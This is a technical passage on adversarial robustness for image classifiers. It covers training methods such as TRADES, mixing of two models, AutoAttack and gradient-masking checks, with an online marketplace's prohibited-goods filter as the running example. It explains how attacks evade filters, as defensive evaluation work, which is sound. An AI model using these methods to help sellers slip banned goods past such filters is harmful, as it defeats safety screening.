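In one example, two features are equally informative, but the first has a lean of 1 and a variance of 1, while the second has a lean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. The best undefended classifier gives the smaller, more consistent feature ten times the weight of the other. It is right 92.1% of the time, but an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.51 reduces this to 1.4%. For that budget, τ is 1 and the weights that maximize robust accuracy are 0.5 and 0.099. They raise robust accuracy to 69.1% but lower clean accuracy to 84.6%, so reaching the highest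 possible robust accuracy against this attack requires giving up 7.5 points of clean accuracy. Kumano proves that a trade-off of this kind persists even with unlimited training tasks and unlimited examples in the input.

Kumano also trained more realistic six-layer transformers to distinguish pairs of image classes they hadn't seen in training, and the loss of clean accuracy depended on the dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 74.6%, which could be chance given the variation between the five runs, while robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%.

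In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) study the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network assigned the image to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. They then estimated the number of independent directions in which the samples varied. This was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an undefended CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for real photos of one class. An undefended network's "cat" images therefore fill almost the whole space of possible pictures, and any photo of a dog has some of them close by.

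Among 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have fewer directions, down to about 250 for the most robust. The number also varied between classes. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, it was 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses. Samples from those classes were recognisable, while samples from most other classes still looked like noise. The correlation is partly built into the method, because a fragile network becomes confident after a tiny change to the starting noise, so its samples remain almost pure noise and vary in nearly every direction. The results illustrate why robustness is so hard to achieve, but they don't explain the loss of clean accuracy, since the undefended network has high clean accuracy even with 3,060 directions.

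### Matching the explanations to the gap

In VanillaBench's comparison with the best undefended model, the accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget is 12.0 points. Comparing models with the same architecture removes 4.4 of those points, which reflect the choice of network and don't need to be explained by a theory of robustness. On ImageNet, it removes 9.4 of 17.9 points.

Much of the remaining gap was avoidable. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.7% clean accuracy, against 87.5% for all 98 models, and are within about two or three points of typical undefended networks of similar design. Since these ten are also more robust, the other models' robustness didn't require losing those six points. The most likely causes are limited data and limited capacity, because the leading models gained mainly from more training images and larger networks. On ImageNet, the ten most robust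 models average 77.9%, nearly five points above the average for all models but still about five points below the typical undefended accuracy of 83.1%.

Non-robust features are the best candidate explanation for the accuracy loss that persists, especially among classes that differ only in fine detail. The size of that loss is unknown. Even the most robust CIFAR-10 model in VanillaBench fails on about a quarter of images under attack, and a model that also withstood those attacks might have to give up more of the information the current model relies on. So a small remaining accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 doesn't show that full robustness would require only a small loss of accuracy.

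The marketplace can investigate its accuracy gap with a few extra training runs. It should first train an undefended filter with the same architecture and photos, then compare its accuracy with the robust filter's for each group of goods in every scenario without an attacker. Next, it can train both filters again on half the photos. If the gap is then much wider, collecting more photos will probably narrow it. If the gap barely changes, a larger network is worth trying. If the robust filter is still less accurate on a group of goods after trying more photos and a larger network, staff should check whether the permitted changes hide the detail that separates those goods from banned ones.

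## Producing candidate models with different balances

Each training run produces one model with its own clean and robust accuracy, so a marketplace has to train several to have a choice. Changing some settings, such as the perturbation budget in training, mostly raises one accuracy at the expense of the other, and models trained with different values trace out a trade-off curve. Using more training images or a larger network can raise both accuracies, which gives the marketplace a better curve to choose from.

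### The perturbation budget in training

A developer who will test at 8/255 can train with a different perturbation budget. A training budget of zero gives ordinary training. As the budget grows, the model usually becomes more robust and less accurate on unaltered images.

For a linear classifier the effect has an exact form. Let s be the score, y the correct label (+1 or −1), and ‖θ‖₁ the sum of the absolute sizes of the weights. Ordinary training lowers log(1 + exp(−y·s)), which is small when the score leans strongly toward the correct label. The worst change within an ℓ∞ budget ε reduces y·s by ε·‖θ‖₁, so adversarial training lowers

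log(1 + exp(−y·s + ε·‖θ‖₁))

The cat-and-dog classifier described earlier has 3,072 weights of ±0.01, so ‖θ‖₁ is 30.72. Training at 8/255 subtracts 0.96 from the correct label's lead on every image, and training at 4/255 subtracts 0.48. Training can reduce this loss by shrinking the weights on pixels that carry little information. A larger budget causes it to shrink more of these weights, which also removes the accuracy those pixels provided.

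Training at a budget above the one in the test doesn't reliably increase robustness. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained CIFAR-10 networks on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial loss. When the training budget rose above 8/255, clean and robust accuracy both fell. For the leaked-model scenario, which has a test budget of 4/255, the marketplace might therefore try training at 2/255, 4/255 and 6/255. For stickers, it could vary the share of the photo that the pattern covers.

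### Weighting clean and adversarial loss

A developer can also keep the budget fixed and train on unaltered and altered images together:

(1 − w) × L(θ, x, y) + w × L(θ, x + δ, y)

With w = 0, this is ordinary training, which leaves robust accuracy near zero at the standard budgets. With w = 1, it is the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, and with w = ½, both losses count equally. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared w = 1 and w = ½ on a small network, ResNet-18, and a larger one, WRN-32-10. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

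| Dataset and network | w = 1 | w = ½ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.3% / 44.4% | 87.3% / 40.1% | +3.0 / −4.3 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-32-10 | 87.3% / 46.1% | 89.3% / 44.8% | +2.0 / −1.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 60.1% / 23.9% | 60.9% / 19.2% | +0.8 / −4.7 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-32-10 | 57.7% / 25.6% | 63.8% / 23.0% | +6.0 / −2.7 |

The amount of robustness lost for each point of clean accuracy gained varies widely. On CIFAR-100, the larger network gains six points of clean accuracy and loses fewer than three points of robustness, while the small one gains less than one point of clean accuracy and loses almost five points of robustness. A small network may lack the capacity to be both accurate and robust. The marketplace can't assume that a weight that worked well in someone else's paper will work as well on its own photos and network.

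### TRADES

TRADES is the most widely used method with an adjustable balance. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived it by splitting the errors a model makes under attack into two kinds:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right without an attack but that lies close enough to its decision boundary for a permitted change to push it across. According to RobustBench figures, the model from Mądry and colleagues has a natural error of 12.9% and a boundary error of 43.1%, which add up to a robust error of 56.0%. Most of its failures under attack are therefore on images it classifies correctly without an attack.

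An artificial task shows how lowering natural error can raise boundary error. Each input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between +1 and −1 in stripes of width ε. An attacker can shift the number by ε. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no natural error, but the attacker can always move an input into the next stripe, so its boundary error is 100%. A classifier that always outputs +1 has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, because its output never changes. If a developer counts each boundary error as β natural errors, the first classifier has a weighted error of β and the second has ½, so the developer should choose the first only if β is below ½.

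A program can't minimise either error directly, because a tiny change to the weights usually changes no answers and so gives no gradient. TRADES replaces each error with a smooth quantity. For natural error it uses the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. An image adds to the boundary error when some permitted change gives it a different answer, so for boundary error TRADES uses the greatest disagreement between the model's outputs on the original and on any permitted alteration. The full objective is:

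min over θ of E [ L(f(x), y) + β × max over δ in S of D(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

Here f(x) is the set of probabilities that the model gives to the labels, and D measures disagreement, usually with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. If the model gives the correct label 90% on the original photo and 60% on the altered one, with the rest going to a single wrong label, the clean loss is 0.11 and the disagreement is 0.23. With β = 1 the total is 0.33, two thirds of it from the disagreement. With β = 6 the total is 1.46, 93% of it from the disagreement, so training will mostly make the model's probabilities for the two photos more similar.

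Zhang and colleagues proved that, for two classes, a sum of this form limits how far robust error can exceed the lowest possible natural error. They also proved that no tighter limit of the same kind holds for every dataset. When they trained a network to separate the handwritten digits 1 and 3, the limit was within 0.007 of the measured value. That is an easy task, and the proof doesn't show that the limit would be as tight for photographs.

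Because only the clean loss uses the correct label, TRADES can use unlabelled photos for the disagreement term, which PGD training can't do. TRADES also needs a slightly different attack, because the disagreement and its gradient are both zero at the original image. The attack first adds a little random noise to the image, then follows the gradient as usual.

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and tested them with a 20-step PGD attack at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255.

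| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 64.8% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% | 51.9% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% | 46.4% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 42.3% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 37.0% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 34.2% |
| 4 | 82.9% | 50.3% | 32.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 31.1% |

Further down the table, each point of clean accuracy lost brings a steadily smaller gain in robust accuracy. The gain is more than six points between β = 0.1 and 0.2, about two points between 1 and 2, and a third of a point between 4 and 5. That last step adds only 0.4 points of robust accuracy in total, about as much as results vary between runs. On handwritten digits, by contrast, raising β from 0.1 to 5 added 4.6 points of robust accuracy and reduced clean accuracy by 0.25 points.

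The table doesn't give the best achievable curve. A larger network reached 88.6% clean and 49.1% robust accuracy with β = 1, and 84.9% and 56.6% with β = 6. The table's robust accuracies are also probably too high. In the *Generalist++* comparison, a ResNet-18 trained with β = 1 scored 45.6% under 20-step PGD but 40.3% under AutoAttack. Some TRADES models also have gradient masking, so each candidate needs its own test against a strong attack.

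If each seven-step training run takes the marketplace 80 hours, trying ten values of β would take 800 hours. Four values, such as 0.2, 1, 3 and 6, would take 320 hours and cover most of the useful range. If two models with neighboring values both look promising, the marketplace can later train another with a value between them.

### When the two gradients conflict

Mixing two losses can make training slow. At each step, the program follows a weighted average of the clean loss's gradient and the adversarial loss's gradient. Suppose the model has only two weights, the clean gradient is (1, 0) and the adversarial gradient is (−0.8, 0.6). With equal weighting, the average is (0.1, 0.3). Following this average lowers each loss only a tenth as fast as following that loss's own gradient. If the gradients were equal and opposite, the average would be zero and training would stop.

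Xue and colleagues measured such conflicts on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their measure multiplies the lengths of the two gradients by one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is large when both gradients are long and point in different directions. They proved an upper limit on this measure that grows with the square of the training budget. In a simple digit task, the measured conflict grew at almost that rate. This growth may explain why a larger budget lowered both accuracies in their weighted-sum training.

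Their remedy, CA-AT, uses the clean gradient alone if the cosine between the two gradients is above a threshold. Otherwise it adds enough of the clean gradient to the adversarial one to bring the cosine between the resulting step and the clean gradient up to the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, the step in the two-weight example becomes (0.8, 0.6). This step lowers the clean loss eight times as fast as the plain average did but raises the adversarial loss, so the rule favours clean accuracy when the gradients conflict severely.

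The method of Xue and colleagues can't remove the conflict, either. When the gradients are exactly opposite, no rule can produce a small step that lowers both losses. Xue and colleagues offer this case as a reason for their method, but their formula also gives a step of zero there. The method's advantage must come from cases where the gradients conflict only partly.

The reported results are striking. The cells give accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with ResNet-18.

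| Test | Equal weighting | CA-AT |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82.4% | 86.6% |
| PGD | 47.0% | 74.4% |
| AutoPGD, a stronger version of PGD | 40.0% | 63.0% |
| FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change | 80.9% | 81.8% |

The gain of four points in clean accuracy is believable, but the robust accuracies need stronger testing. A score of 74.4% would put a small network trained without extra data at the top of the RobustBench leaderboard. Switching from PGD to AutoPGD lowers robust accuracy by 11 points, so a stronger attack might lower it further. FAB barely lowered even the equally weighted model's accuracy, which shows that the attack was weak as configured. The comparison doesn't include full AutoAttack results for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, where Xue and colleagues ran AutoAttack, the advantage was smaller. A developer can reasonably train one candidate this way, but shouldn't expect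 27 extra points of robustness from it.

### More data and larger networks

Extra images can improve both accuracies even without labels. In robust self-training, a developer trains an ordinary model, uses it to label new images, and then trains adversarially on the old and new images. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this removes the trade-off in linear regression without noise.

In the three-weight example from the previous section, the true weights were (1, 0, 1), ordinary training found (0, 0, 1), and adding one correctly labelled altered example raised the average squared error from 1 to 2.75. Robust self-training also fits both examples, but among the weights that do so, it picks those whose predictions on unlabelled examples are closest to the ordinary model's. If the second input has ten times the variance of the first, the result is roughly (0.91, 0.09, 1), and the error falls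 to 0.09. The unlabelled examples help because they show which input varies most, and therefore which weight would add most to the error if it were wrong.

Developers can also generate images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on between 5 million and 100 million generated images. They used seven image generators of different quality. To the results they fitted a formula of this form:

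loss = A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. A larger network shrinks A / Nᵃ, and more images shrink B / Dᵇ. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and images. B and E are lower when the generated images look more like real ones.

According to the fit, a developer with high-quality images and ten times the computation should use about three times as many weights and three times as many images. Earlier record-holding networks were too large for the computation used to train them. Bartoldson and colleagues rebalanced network size and number of images, and trained a network with 79 million weights that reached 93.1% clean and 71.6% robust accuracy. The previous record-holder took the same amount of computation to train, but had 267 million weights and reached 70.7% robust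 accuracy. The fit also predicts that halving the size of the best network for a given amount of computation, and training it longer to compensate, takes only about 10% more computation. A filter that checks every new listing would soon save more than that, because a smaller network needs less computation for each check.

Their best model, trained with TRADES at β = 5, is the RobustBench leader mentioned earlier, with 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy. In the table above, a small network trained with the same β and no extra data reached 81.7% and 50.6%. Part of the difference comes from other improvements in training, and the two tests used different attacks, but no choice of β could raise clean accuracy by 12 points while also making the model far more robust.

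The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance with these methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. Their best model took slightly more than 10²¹ operations.

To see whether people would do better, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled their best model. They identified about 64% of them on average. If they also identified all 7,371 images that the model got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues used the team's answers and GPT-4's to judge that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Some showed nothing recognisable, and others appeared to show a different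 animal. Without those images, the model's robust accuracy would be 79.5% rather than 73.7%.

This qualifies the earlier argument that 8/255 is too small a budget to merge two CIFAR-10 classes, because a change computed on a robust model can still make a small, unclear photo ambiguous. The human estimate is rough because it comes from three people, all researchers on the project, and the attack targeted the model rather than them. The agreement between 90% and 90.5% could easily be a coincidence.

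Research since then suggests that the quality of the data matters as much as its quantity. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models that had learned from between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They used visible changes such as geometric patterns, added objects, blur and artistic restyling, without computing any gradients. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that an alteration makes the model get wrong. Across the models, it followed this line:

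attack success rate = 55.5 − 3.16 × log₁₀(number of training images)

Each tenfold increase in data lowered the rate by about 3.2 percentage points, from 36% for the smallest dataset to 23% for the largest. A tenfold increase in model size lowered it by 13.4 points. Models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so the estimate for data probably includes some of the benefit of size. DINOv2-G, which was trained on a carefully selected dataset, had the lowest rate, at 10.3%. Models trained on about 155 times as much web data came close but didn't beat it.

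The marketplace can apply these results to its simple-edit and sticker scenarios but not to its leaked-model scenario, since none of the attacks followed a gradient. In one experiment, Zimmerli and colleagues trained three ResNet-50 networks on photos covered with coloured geometric patterns. The networks learned to handle new shapes but not new colours, so a marketplace that trains on stickers should vary their colours as well as their shapes and positions.

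### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Few developers train an image model from scratch. They usually take a network that someone else has pretrained on a large image collection and fine-tune it on their own photos. Researchers have recently studied how to make this fine-tuning adversarial.

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) compares three ways to adversarially fine-tune a ViT-B transformer pretrained on ImageNet with standard training. The first updates all the weights, and the other two train fewer parameters. LoRA freezes the network and trains small added matrices. SAFT, the paper's own method, uses one pass through the data to find the weights with the largest gradients on adversarial examples, then trains only those. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack at 8/255.

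| What training updates | Share of weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further (undefended) | 0% | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| All weights | 100% | 85.0% | 41.2% |
| LoRA matrices | 5.5% | 79.5% | 38.6% |
| Weights that SAFT selects | 3.6% | 82.6% | 41.6% |

Even with ordinary pretraining, the network had the usual loss of clean accuracy. Full fine-tuning lowered it by 11 points, and the less resource-intensive methods lowered it by more. SAFT matched full fine-tuning on robustness for this network but fell about two points short on two other transformers. It also takes as long as full fine-tuning because the program still computes every gradient. Its practical benefit is that it uses about 15% less memory.

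The choice of weights matters. Selecting the same number of weights using gradients on unaltered images produced a fine-tuned model with only 54.3% clean accuracy and 25.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 82.6% and 44.4% for SAFT. LoRA did especially badly on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, reaching 4.9% robust accuracy, compared with 14.9% for full fine-tuning and 14.3% for SAFT. A team that uses LoRA to save memory should fully fine-tune at least one candidate to check how much robustness it is giving up.

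Changing the fine-tuning loss also produces different balances. When all weights were fine-tuned, TRADES gave ViT-B 86.2% clean and 41.4% robust accuracy. MART, which puts more emphasis on images the model gets wrong, gave 75.9% and 44.7%. The two models are a useful pair of candidates because MART's has about three points more robust accuracy and about ten points less clean accuracy.

A developer can also start from a model that is already robust. Xue and colleagues took transformers that other researchers had adversarially pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them to recognise bird species and dog breeds. CA-AT gave better pairs of accuracies than the weighted sum, and the gains were larger than on ordinary datasets. The marketplace has some reason to try this, because telling a banned knife from a kitchen knife is more like telling dog breeds apart than telling dogs from trucks.

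### New training objectives

Researchers constantly propose new training objectives, and most papers report a better trade-off. Many of the gains disappear when the methods are compared using the same network, data and attack. A method that looks six points better than TRADES may have used a larger network or a million extra images.

Generalist, which Wang and colleagues introduce in *Generalist++*, trains two networks with the same structure, one only on unaltered images and the other only on adversarial examples. A third copy holds a slowly moving average of their weights. Later in training, the program periodically copies this average back into both networks to keep their weights close enough for averaging to work. The developer keeps only the averaged copy, which is no larger than an ordinary model. With a ten-step attack, the network trained on unaltered images adds about 9% to the computation,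 because its updates don't involve an attack.

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified the training images near the decision boundary, which they defined as those whose classification an attack could flip with a tenth of the usual budget. Unexpectedly, reducing the adversarial changes made to these images during training, even to nothing, hardly affected the final model's robustness, although it did affect clean accuracy. Reducing the changes to the other images damaged robustness badly. Their method therefore uses smaller changes near the boundary. It also trains the model to respond smoothly, so that its output for a blend of two altered versions of a photo matches the blend of its outputs for the unaltered versions.

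All the models in the next table are ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 without extra data, and the robust accuracies come from AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Comparison | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Generalist++* | PGD training | 84.3% | 44.4% |
| *Generalist++* | TRADES, β = 1 | 87.9% | 40.3% |
| *Generalist++* | Generalist | 89.1% | 46.1% |
| *Robust Alignment* | PGD training | 82.9% | 46.7% |
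| *Robust Alignment* | TRADES | 79.7% | 47.6% |
| *Robust Alignment* | Robust Alignment | 83.7% | 47.9% |

Even here, the two results for PGD training differ by more than a point in clean accuracy and more than two in robust accuracy, because the teams used different training settings. Each new method should therefore be compared with the baseline from its own paper. On that comparison, Generalist gains 4.8 points in clean accuracy and 1.7 in robust accuracy, while Robust Alignment gains 0.8 and 1.2, respectively.

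The gain from Generalist is large enough to be useful, though it shrinks on harder data. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Generalist raised clean accuracy by 1.5 points and robust accuracy by 0.9. Part of Generalist's gain may come from averaging weights over time, which also helps ordinary multi-step training. The gain from Robust Alignment is small, but it remained when the team added the method to ReBAT, a stronger method that already averages weights. Clean accuracy rose from 82.1% to 82.8% and robust accuracy from 50.7% to 51.7%.

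A much larger claim turned out to be wrong. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, gave every class a matching "dummy" class. The model could put an altered dog in the dummy dog class, and a final step then changed the answer back to "dog". On the same ResNet-18 baseline as in *Robust Alignment*, this appeared to raise clean accuracy from 82.9% to 88.8% and robust accuracy from 46.7% to 58.6%. But AutoAttack only pushes an image away from its true class, so the image could land in the dummy class and still count as correct. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, pushed images away from both classes at once and measured a robust accuracy of 29.5%, well below the plain model's score under AutoAttack. Any double-digit gain from a new objective is a reason to look for a flaw in the test.

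### Mixing two finished models

A developer who already has an accurate model and a robust one can combine their answers without training anything new. The simplest mixture is a weighted average of their probabilities:

p(x) = (1 − α) × p_accurate(x) + α × p_robust(x)

The system uses only the robust model when α = 1 and only the accurate one when α = 0. Suppose α is 0.6 and a seller uploads an unaltered photo of a legal kitchen knife. The accurate model gives "allowed" 99%, but the robust model wrongly gives "prohibited" 70%. The mixture correctly favors "allowed", with 0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.30, or about 58%. Now suppose an attacker alters a photo of a banned knife. The alteration makes the accurate model give "allowed" 99%, but the robust model gives "prohibited" 90%. The mixture gives "prohibited" about 54%, so the system still rejects the photo. If the robust model had given "prohibited"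 only 70%, the system would have allowed it.

How confident the robust model is therefore decides whether mixing works. In the worst case under attack, the accurate model is completely certain of a wrong label. The mixture still gives the right answer if the robust model's lead for the correct label over that wrong one is greater than

(1 − α) / α

which is 0.67 for α = 0.6 and 0.25 for α = 0.8. On an unaltered photo, when the accurate model is completely certain of the right label, the same threshold applies in reverse. The mixture corrects the robust model's mistake if the wrong label's lead is smaller than the threshold. The ideal robust model would be right by wide margins and wrong by narrow ones.

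In an invented example, a robust model has 88% clean and 50% robust accuracy, and α is 0.67, which puts the threshold at about 0.5. Two thirds of the model's errors on clean photos have leads below 0.5, and the accurate model is certain and right on all of those photos, so clean accuracy could rise by eight points to 96%. If nine tenths of the robust model's correct answers under attack have leads above 0.5, robust accuracy would fall by at most five points, to 45%.

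MixedNUTS, a 2024 method from Bai and colleagues, improves this trade-off by changing the robust model's confidence before mixing, without retraining either model. Robust models tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. MixedNUTS widens this difference by passing the robust model's scores through a nonlinear function with three adjustable numbers. The mixture is then more likely to keep the robust model's confident answers when an attack fools the accurate model, and to use the accurate model's correct answers when the robust model is unsure.

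Mixing produces many candidates quickly. Once the marketplace has one accurate and one robust filter, it can run both on the tuning photos, save their probabilities, and compute clean accuracy for twenty values of α in seconds. Robust accuracy takes longer because the attack has to target the mixture itself, and the most effective alteration changes with α. Twenty of these tests still take far less time than twenty 80-hour training runs.

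Every photo has to pass through both networks when the system is in use, which doubles the computation if they are the same size. At 0.02 seconds per pass, 100,000 photos a day would need another 33 minutes of processor time, a negligible amount for the marketplace. A car that must react to each camera frame within a few hundredths of a second might not have time for the second pass. Generalist avoids the second pass by averaging weights instead of answers, but the developer then has to train again for every new balance.

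## Testing the candidates

The marketplace now has perhaps a dozen candidate filters: several trained with TRADES at different values of β, one fine-tuned from a robust model, and some that mix an accurate filter with a robust one. During training, the marketplace scored them with a short PGD attack. Those scores are good enough to rule out failed runs, but they overstate every candidate's robustness, far more for some than for others, so a fair comparison needs stronger attacks.

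### AutoAttack

Until 2020, most papers tested a new defence with PGD or a weaker attack, using settings that the defence's designers had picked. A poor step size or loss can make a weak model look strong. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) replaced these choices with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that needs no tuning.

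| Attack | How it searches | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD on the ordinary loss, halving the step size when progress slows and returning to the best point so far | Models on which a fixed step size fails |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | The same search with a different loss, aimed in turn at nine likely wrong labels | Models with scores so large that the ordinary loss has no gradient |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that alters the answer | Some models that defeat attacks based on raising a loss |
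| Square Attack | Tries random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries | Models with useless gradients |

The second loss is there because the ordinary one depends on the size of a model's scores. Suppose the correct label scores 10 and two wrong ones score 6 and 2, which gives the wrong labels a combined probability of about 2%. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change any of the model's answers, but the wrong labels' probability falls to about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, which the computer rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero as well, and PGD has no direction to follow. The DLR loss avoids this by dividing one difference between scores by another:

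−(correct score − best wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

In the example, this ratio is −(10 − 6) / (10 − 2) = −0.5, both before and after the multiplication. The attack is designed to raise the ratio above zero, where a wrong label scores higher than the correct one.

Each attack runs only on the images that survived the previous ones, so an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The table shows why it matters to use varied attacks. It gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, at ℓ∞ budgets of about 8/255, for the model from Mądry and colleagues and for defences published in 2019 and 2020 by Atzmon, Chan, Pang, Xiao and their colleagues.

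| Model | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Atzmon | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Chan | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| Pang | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| Xiao | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

Three of the four attacks fail badly on at least one of these models. FAB didn't fool Xiao's model on any image it had classified correctly. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models. In all but one case, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10 points.

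The maintainers of the RobustBench leaderboard run AutoAttack themselves rather than accept the submitted figure. If anyone finds a stronger attack on an entry, they list the lower result beside AutoAttack's. Croce and colleagues also exclude three kinds of model: those with gradients of zero (for example, because they round their inputs), those whose answers are partly random, and those that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. Such designs often stop standard attacks from working without making the model much more robust.

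The marketplace has to adapt AutoAttack before using it. The DLR loss needs at least three labels, and the targeted version needs four, but the photo filter has only "allowed" and "prohibited". The tester can use the difference between the two scores instead. In Croce and Hein's comparison, a loss of this kind did about as well as DLR on most models, but one model's measured robust accuracy was up to 21 points higher than with DLR, so the other attacks in the sequence remain important. The tester should attack only photos of prohibited goods, since sellers have no reason to get allowed goods flagged. The site's compression step rounds pixel values, so the complete system belongs to a group that RobustBench excludes.

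### Signs of gradient masking

A model with gradient masking still has adversarial examples within the budget, but attacks that follow the gradient can't find them. Carlini and colleagues list results that should make a tester suspicious:

- An attack that doesn't use gradients succeeds on images where a white-box attack failed.
- Examples computed on a different model work better than examples computed on the model itself.
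- A one-step attack beats a multi-step one.
- Raising the budget lowers the attack's success rate.
- Random changes within the budget cause errors that the attack missed.
- Accuracy stays above guessing at an enormous budget. At ℓ∞ 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture plain grey, so no model can truly do better than guessing.

An ideal white-box attack would succeed at least as often as a black-box attack, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. An ideal attack would also succeed at least as often with a large budget as with a small one, because the large budget allows every change that the small one does. A tester should also double the number of steps and check whether the attack fools more images. If it does, the original attack hadn't finished. With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks generally finish within 100 to 1,000 steps,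 while black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries.

AutoAttack includes one such check, printing a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. Croce and colleagues added the warning because Square Attack had done far better than the gradient attacks against Xiao's defence. When they ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, the defence's robust accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. The original paper had reported 52.4%.

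Passing every check proves little, since Carlini and colleagues expect some completely ineffective defences to pass. They put more weight on adaptive attacks. The tester studies how the defence works, asks why existing attacks might fail against it, and builds one designed to avoid those problems. How to adapt the attack depends on the defence. If it rounds or compresses the input, the tester can compute the gradient as if that step did nothing, then check the resulting image on the real system. If it adds randomness, the tester can average the gradient over many random draws (Croce and Hein used 20). If it changes what counts as a correct answer, the tester needs a new loss, as Yu and colleagues did when they broke the dummy-class defence described earlier.

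This takes skilled work, so the marketplace should focus it on the candidates where standard attacks are most likely to fail. A plain adversarially trained network is a low priority. For the model from Mądry and colleagues, which many groups have attacked, Croce and colleagues found that the best two attacks differed by only 0.03 points. The mixtures of two filters deserve more attention, because the accurate filter's near-certain probabilities can make the gradient of the combined output vanish. The marketplace should also attack every finalist as a whole system, including the compression step.

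### Masking in TRADES

Even a standard training method can produce a masked model by chance. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained CIFAR-100 models several times, changing only the random seed. The table compares two of the runs.

| Test | Normal run | Masked run |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.4% | 28.7% |
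| Square Attack | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack | 20.3% | 10.4% |

A team that chose between these models by clean accuracy and PGD accuracy would pick the one with masked gradients, which scores higher on both but is half as robust as the other. Comparing PGD with Square Attack reveals the masking, because Square Attack doesn't use gradients and so should not be stronger than PGD.

Li and colleagues then trained ten models at each of several settings and counted a run as masked if its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. These are the counts at a learning rate of 0.1.

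| β | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

A lower learning rate can reduce masking. With β = 3 and batches of 128, lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 cut the number of masked runs from ten to zero, though at β = 1 all ten runs were still masked. Masking was more common on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which has fewer classes.

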